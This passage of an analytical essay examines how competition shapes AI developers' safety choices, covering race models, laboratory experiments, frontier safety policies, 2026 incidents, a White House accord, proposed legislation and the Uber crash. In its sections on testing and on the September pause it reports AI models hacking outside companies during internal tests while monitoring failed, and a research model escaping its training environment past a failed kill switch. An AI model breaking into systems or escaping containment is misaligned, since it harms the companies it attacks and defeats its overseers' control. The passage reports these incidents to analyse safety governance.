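The share of the gap between 75 and 6 percent that the prize explains depends on whether the prize or the externality is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and the prize then accounts only for the remaining fall to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the damage gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65 percent, but neither order is more correct. If the chance of catastrophe at full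 speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize's share is 69 percent in the first order and 20 percent in the second, with an average of 44.

Separating the two forces is useful for comparing remedies. Measures that help customers switch to a latecomer would reduce the prize, for example, while making labs pay for the harm they do to others would reduce the externality. Because both forces are structural causes, separating them doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from structure.

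### What Gan's numbers rest on

Gan's figures of 18 months and 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the competition so that they choose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for labs to race this fast, but not that competition actually makes them do so. At that strength, a lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. That advantage is not extreme, which makes the scenario easier to take seriously.

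Other inputs matter more. If a full-speed takeoff had less than about a 12 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, no prize, however strong, would reproduce the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind. The common rule also maximizes only the labs' joint profits. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour going even slower, and customers' benefits from getting better AI earlier, which would favour going faster.

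In this model too, catastrophe is more likely with more rivals. The chance is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger if the pace stays the same. If each new lab does add its own danger, labs may respond by spending less on capability, as in Polborn's model, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

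Racing labs also offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster, much as drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would find speed less dangerous and go faster, so it would fall only to 66 percent.

### One lab slows down

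If one of the three labs in Gan's model adopts the pace of the common rule on its own, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs. Most of it comes from the lab's own restraint. The model's formulas give a chance of about 61 percent if the rivals do not slow at all, so their response to the lab's example lowers the chance by only about four percentage points.

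Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. When one of three labs slows slightly, its rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In Gan's main scenario the ratio is exactly three, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change what the others do. A lab that hopes to lead by example would need to know this ratio, which would be hard to estimate because the industry's largest rewards lie in the future.

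A promise by all three labs to go slowly would not hold in this model either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but it sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not change the pace of the race.

In the model, labs would slow to the pace of a common rule, even without one, if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each lab would have to count all the danger its research added, because its findings would advance everyone's systems. But real labs publish late and keep some findings secret, and their publications also reach foreign competitors. Where the danger comes from misuse, which the model leaves out, publishing the findings could make matters worse.

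### Firms that can watch and respond

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep it. Real firms can speed up again when a rival cheats, and that threat can hold both back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

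Suppose that a year of development at full speed adds 40 percentage points to a firm's profit growth and takes 20 points from its rival's, and that safety research can keep up only if development runs at half speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year, and if both keep to half speed, by 10 percent. Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's growth by 10 points, while a firm that slows down alone loses 20 points, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before.

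When the risk is constant, each firm weighs these costs against the hazard it would avoid by slowing down. If that hazard is below 10 percent a year, a slow pace cannot last, because each firm does better by racing. Above 20 percent, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival races, so permanent racing is not stable. Between 10 and 20 percent, the firms may both race or both go slowly, depending on what each expects the other to do. Both prefer the slow pace throughout this range, but neither can bring it about alone.

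This undercuts the claim that competitors can never restrain themselves without a binding rule, but it is only partly reassuring. Because the firms consider only their own profits, they race when the risk is low, even though a disaster would harm the public far more than it would harm them.

Restraint in the middle range also depends on how soon firms notice a rival's progress. If a firm can develop a model internally for a long time before its rival finds out, it can build a large lead, and the slow pace breaks down. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that information makes a race more dangerous. Teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt the leader to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms interact every day and can use the same information to punish a rival that abandons the slow pace. Information is more likely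 to help where firms can still change course after they receive it.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop developing a technology only once, and permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they don't push the technology beyond a definite limit. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster strikes. A firm also has no reason to stop if it thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. When trust between the firms is moderate, finding out somewhat faster can make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

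### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. People often describe the AI race this way to argue that restraint is hopeless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this premise and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A later essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the race may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. The release model could produce either game, depending on how much of the market the first mover keeps.

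The essay derives a risk threshold from three quantities: the gain from winning (W), the loss in a catastrophe (D) and the chance that whoever builds the technology causes a catastrophe (p). A side whose rival holds back expects (1 − p)W − pD from building and zero from holding back too, so it prefers to hold back when p is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 1 percent if D is 99 times W. Below the threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, neither side wants to break an agreement to hold back as long as the other complies, so the agreement needs verification but no punishment.

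Some executives say they have such preferences. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. An executive risks little by endorsing a pause that he does not expect to happen.

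The essay's threshold is convincing for a person who expects to die in the catastrophe, but less so for a company concerned only with profit. A company can lose no more than it is worth, while winning might multiply its value. If winning would add three times its present value, D is a third of W and the threshold rises to 75 percent. The same race can therefore be a stag hunt for the people who run the companies and a prisoner's dilemma for their shareholders. Which view governs a decision to deploy depends on who controls the company, which can't be determined by game theory.

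### People in a laboratory race

All these models assume that competitors calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players won 50 each.

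Choosing Unsafe carried a private risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a tied nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum, a player can expect about 7 units if both players always choose Unsafe and 59 if both always choose Safe. With the 10 percent maximum, always choosing Unsafe is slightly better for both, at 61 units.

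Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60, and that a person's general willingness to take risks would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The 60 and 90 percent groups behaved almost identically. The researchers then added a 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often, so people did respond to the size of the risk.

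The results that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that researchers did not specify in advance. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. In one of the main analyses, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next. But in another analysis, which accounted for differences in how often each pair chose Unsafe overall, the association was much smaller and could plausibly have been chance (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which could make players seem to be copying each other.

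The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. After rounds in which both players had played safely, those who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those further behind tended to choose it less often. The idea is plausible, and earlier experiments on contests support it in some settings, but this study does not establish it, and it is worth testing again.

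### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included both researchers repeated the game with language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

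Each model's play also varied less than people's. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and the human players used all eleven. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games. A model can therefore be a poor stand-in for people even when its average is close to theirs, as GPT-5.4-nano's is at 54 percent.

The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues examined a small model outside the group of seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the game only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. Its choices also changed when they described the same game with a different story.

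Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, and unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size. For GPT-5-nano, the effect of its position in the race depended on how the prompt described the company's executive. Without a description, it chose Unsafe in 20 percent of decisions when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt gave the executive a taste for risk, the model chose Unsafe in 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. These results come from particular language models and prompts, and they don't help to decide between Polborn and the theories in which more rivals are worse.

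### From players to companies

In the human experiment, cautious people did not play much more safely than bold ones. If they had, choosing more cautious executives would look like a promising remedy under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent. The result mildly supports looking at the situation instead of the person, though the researchers measured attitudes to risk with a single choice between gambles, which may be too crude to detect a real effect.

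The experiment can't show that competition itself makes people less safe, because every participant had exactly one rival, leaving no solo players for comparison. It also doesn't test the theories of shared catastrophe, because playing Unsafe endangered only the player's own winnings. Players could see their opponent's last move and accumulated risk after every round, whereas a company seldom knows how thoroughly a competitor has tested its next model. The players could not talk to each other or make agreements, and they had no customers, courts or safety staff to answer to.

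For someone studying real companies, these games are most useful for suggesting what to look for in company records, namely whether firms shorten their testing after they learn that a competitor has done so. Even if they do, the competitor may not be the cause, because both firms may be hurrying for the same reason, such as a new chip or impatient investors. Researchers could help separate these explanations in the laboratory by giving each participant a computer-controlled rival that plays Safe or Unsafe at random, and having a comparison group develop the same technology with no rival.

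## What happened to companies' safety promises under competition

In several models of firms racing each other, a company that has promised to go slowly gains by breaking its promise. Developers of the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, have publicly made promises of this kind. In a frontier safety policy, a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them.

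OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each danger has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

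OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. A group of its safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The law now covers some of the same issues. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, but the company keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond its legal duties. Its leaders can loosen those extra practices at any time.

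Rivals can also improve each other's policies. OpenAI says Meta's policy helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Once one company publishes a good procedure, another can adopt it at little cost, but promises to delay or stop are harder to copy because a company that keeps them loses sales.

### Clauses about rivals

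In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to allow for competitors' behavior. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

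The case for such a clause depends on how much harm a safeguard prevents. If a criminal can get the same instructions from a rival's unprotected model, a refusal by OpenAI's model may protect nobody, while still annoying a chemist with an innocent question. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and there are good grounds for criticism even if OpenAI applies all four conditions honestly.

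Suppose two established developers each block 90 percent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50 percent. Attackers go to the newcomer. If the established developers then both cut their blocking to 60 percent, they would add little to the danger and still block more than the newcomer. But if the newcomer later goes bankrupt and withdraws its model, attackers will return to the established developers, where 40 percent of attempts will succeed instead of 10 percent.

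If both developers had weak safeguards, neither could fix the problem alone, because attackers would use the other's model. Each could also cite the other's weak safeguards to justify not strengthening its own. OpenAI has made a general commitment to reassess its safeguards when new evidence emerges, but none of the four conditions in its announcement requires it to restore them to their previous level.

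The argument also works much better for misuse than for accidents. A criminal can choose the least protected model, but when an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the harm adds to any caused by accidents with competitors' agents. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore stop it from weakening safeguards against accidents, whatever its rivals do.

A safety promise that holds only while rivals are careful is more likely to lapse as the number of rivals grows. If each of five rivals has a 10 percent chance of releasing a badly protected model in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will do so is 41 percent. With ten rivals, it is 65 percent. The least careful company can then free all the others from their promises, even if most of them would have preferred to keep theirs.

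Anthropic had gone further than most developers by committing to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument for a common rule, but it does not show that stopping alone achieves nothing. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint still achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a rule that bound all three labs. Anthropic could reply that a lab that falls behind also loses influence over rivals and regulators, but that reasoning would justify almost any step a careful company took to keep up.

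Both policies make some sense as offers to wait as long as rivals do. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a slow pace only if they quickly notice a rival's progress, and AI developers seldom know what a rival is training next. A company that has to guess, and would lose customers by wrongly trusting a rival, will tend to assume the rival has stopped waiting.

### What is known about testing time

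Citing unnamed sources, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. The Decoder also mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The only people who know about such cuts may be insiders who would lose their jobs for speaking openly. But outsiders cannot check anonymous accounts against a test plan, and those accounts may come mostly from people who were unhappy with the schedule.

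OpenAI's own documents show that its release schedule shaped how it tests its models. The 2025 framework says that more frequent releases require tests that can keep up, and OpenAI described a growing set of automated evaluations alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse. The documents do not show whether OpenAI dropped useful tests, or whether rivals caused the faster schedule.

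The evidence is better for models that developers use internally. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, speaking under his own name, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports his remarks alongside admissions by two developers. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

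These admissions show that the safeguards were off, but not that competition was the reason. A developer testing how well a model can hack may have to switch off the refusals that would stop it from trying. Chan called the missing safeguards only "potentially a factor" in the incidents and did not point to a specific case. The inadequate monitoring seems harder to excuse. According to Gioino, OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing.

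Monitoring costs money, so competition can push companies to do less of it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run and every use of a model with tools. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. A lab with a fixed budget that monitored everything at this rate would get about 17 percent less work done than a rival that monitored nothing. Customers can't see whether a lab monitors the models it runs internally, so concern for its reputation gives it much less reason to do so than it would for a released product.

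By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's protections for internal use. This is the company's own account of its practice.

### A pause in August

The hardest test of OpenAI's policy came in the summer of 2026. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company stopped its research models from running code or using tools with internet access, then restored these functions one workload at a time. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cybersecurity abilities.

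On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. The company said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported outside estimates that the computing used to investigate the hack had by itself cost between $4 million and $15 million.

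Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies had swapped their usual roles as both prepared to go public. OpenAI slowed down even though its closest rival had just declined to, which suggests that competition does not always override safety promises. OpenAI did not invoke its clause about rivals in its statement.

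Still, smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued during the pause. OpenAI also had reasons to pause even without its promise, because its models had just attacked another company and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Competition for staff can therefore push a company towards caution, against the pressure from competition for customers.

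It is hard to say whether OpenAI strictly kept its promise. The policy required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some Astra training in August under new security requirements, while the evidence about the model was still preliminary. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. If the August requirements amounted to a Critical standard, the company complied. But OpenAI decides what that standard is, and it was rewriting the whole policy at the time.

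The company told Axios that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a fair reason to revise it, and the August changes were stricter than the practices they replaced. But a company that rewrites its rules when they first start to constrain it could just as easily loosen them, and outsiders would then have to work out from the new text which commitments it had dropped.

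### From calls to slow down to the White House

By late August, the frontier companies had signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, though none had stopped development. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

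A few days later, on September 12, Amodei wrote in a published essay, "We must slow the pace." He wanted companies to bring in outside evaluators, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he also wanted democratic governments to work with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

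President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers of AI and later repeated that he would not slow it down. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote in a post quoted in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). He did not name an opponent in the post, but in American politics this argument is usually about China. The argument is that if the United States slows down and China does not, Americans lose their lead and the world gets the dangerous technology anyway.

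This is Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause, applied to countries instead of companies. It has some force against a long halt by one country, but much less against rules that cause little delay, such as independent checks on whether a lab's monitoring works. A country with a lead can also give up part of it for safety and still stay ahead. Amodei's proposal to include authoritarian governments directly addresses this argument, though he evidently doubted how far they would cooperate. Governments would need some way to verify each other's compliance, since each would have strong reasons to suspect the others of secret work.

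Investors also pushed for speed. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to keep offering better models to justify the valuations at which they hoped to sell shares. He also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

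On September 20, another OpenAI model, a research model, escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. A week later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In October, it described its stronger defences and the resumption of frontier training in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

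On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
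- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, an internal team that finds a problem is little use unless somebody can make executives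 listen. The board committee might do that, but its members also answer for the company's commercial success.

Audits could still reduce distrust between rivals, but only if companies learned each other's results. A company that knew its rivals' controls worked would have less reason to fear that its own caution was giving them an advantage. Under the accord, auditors report to the board of the company they are auditing, so rivals learn little unless that company publishes the findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might help. Mills notes doubts about the independence of some evaluators, because they share funders and close ties with the industry.

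### Limits for every developer

In November 2026 OpenAI began asking for limits that would also apply to its competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4. The measure is useful because it changes smoothly as models improve. But developers would have to test on the same text, and perplexity cannot measure everything a model can do with tools.

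A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI gives the familiar reason that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the level at which the first check applies or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Until someone specifies these, a company can support the proposal without accepting any particular delay.

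Members of the US Congress have proposed to make some limits compulsory. According to the news site Transformer, three major proposals were pending in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would require:

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
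| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A rule like this would remove the excuse that a clause about rivals gives a company, at least for rivals that the law covers. If every developer needs approval before release, none can gain a head start by skipping the tests, and none has to guess whether its competitors are running them. However, approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the models involved were in an internal test at OpenAI. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing that its monitoring was inadequate.

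Legislators also struggle to keep pace. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, longer than the time between Anthropic's change of policy and the proposals for shared limits. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. A law that names particular tests could be out of date before it takes effect, so a regulator would need the power to change the tests.

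### Who gains from the rules

The leading companies may also be interested in regulation because they would benefit from rules that kept cheaper competitors out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. According to the OpenRouter figures, the leading American developers quickly lost share in that market during 2026.

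The timing doesn't prove this motive, because the warnings also followed a series of break-ins by the companies' own models. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence of sincerity, since they delayed its own research but not its competitors'. But executives can be sincerely worried and still prefer the version of a rule that hurts them least, so the rule's design is a better guide to its effects than anyone's motives.

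Fixed costs favour large companies. A $5 million audit takes 0.1 percent of a $5 billion budget but 10 percent of a $50 million one. Costs that grow with the amount of computing, such as the cost of OpenAI's monitoring, fall more evenly on large and small companies. A threshold based on a model's ability, like the one OpenAI proposes, would affect the most advanced developers first and might not cover a cheaper, weaker model.

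OpenAI wants the first shared check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. If a regulator turned this into a duty to monitor every model in use, developers of open-weight models could not comply, because they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Such a rule would protect the incumbents' prices, but it would also address a real danger, since a developer cannot stop misuse it does not know about.

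## How market pressure reached engineers at Uber and Boeing

Companies face competition through lost orders, a falling valuation or a rival's better product, but the people who set a braking limit or write a pilot's manual mostly deal with a manager's target and a deadline. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. Investigators obtained internal records that companies normally keep private, and these show how market pressure can turn into targets and deadlines for employees. Boeing's software was not AI, but like Uber's, it acted automatically on faulty information while people were supposed to catch its mistakes.

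### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

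| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
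| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked after it.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded her previous locations, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

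Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g, or a very abrupt increase in braking. In an emergency, the software waited one second before braking, to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over. If the car could still avoid a collision without exceeding those limits, it braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

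The limits on how hard and how abruptly the car could brake probably mattered more than the one-second delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept to both limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at a little over 30 mph. Braking at 0.71 g immediately, with no limit on abruptness, would have brought the speed below 20 mph.

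### Why the brakes were off

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber deactivated whenever its self-driving system was in control. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track, and the same model either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

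Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB technical reasons for switching the system off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Uber said it had added the one-second delay because of false alarms.

Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* provides independent evidence of the problem with false alarms. In it, a former operator, Ryan Kelley, describes a day in December 2017 when a new software release made his car brake hard for people who were only walking on the sidewalk. After three hours he had a pounding head and tunnel vision. Sudden stops can also endanger the driver behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded with its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB did not attribute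 these collisions to sudden braking.

Press reports added a commercial motive. Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that, according to employees and internal documents, the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. He was due to take a test ride around April 2018, which staff called "Dara's ride". None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions the ride or Uber's rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that engineers feared looking bad beside competitors goes beyond what the investigators established.

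The technical and commercial explanations can both be true. A car that brakes for shadows endangers the driver behind it and embarrasses the company in a demonstration. Uber said it wanted to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", as quoted in Engadget's *NTSB's preliminary report on Uber crash focuses on emergency braking* (2018), which fits either motive. A blog post about the press investigation, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, adds that the word "disabled" may be misleading, because Uber's emergency braking may never have worked well enough to use.

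After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. Both systems were active when testing resumed nine months later. The technical obstacle was therefore real but solvable, and Uber had chosen to test on public roads before solving it. The NTSB faulted the company for removing a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

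### From two operators to one

The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger for Uber's decision in the autumn of 2017 to cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other recorded problems on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. It described this to the NTSB as an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles.

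Uber's self-driving unit needed to log more test miles. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* relays New York Times reporting that Khosrowshahi had considered closing the unit when he joined in 2017. Its cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per operator intervention, while Waymo, Google's sister company, had reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention and General Motors 1,200. Companies count interventions differently and test on different roads, but that probably can't explain such a large gap. Uber's total test mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash.

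Uber also had a wider financial reason to hurry. Fortune (2018) reported that the company was losing large sums every quarter and hoped self-driving cars would free it from having to pay drivers. Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

Some employees told managers that a lone operator might stop paying attention. Uber replied that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not for safety. The NTSB disagreed, because a second person can spot hazards and remind the operator to watch the road. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

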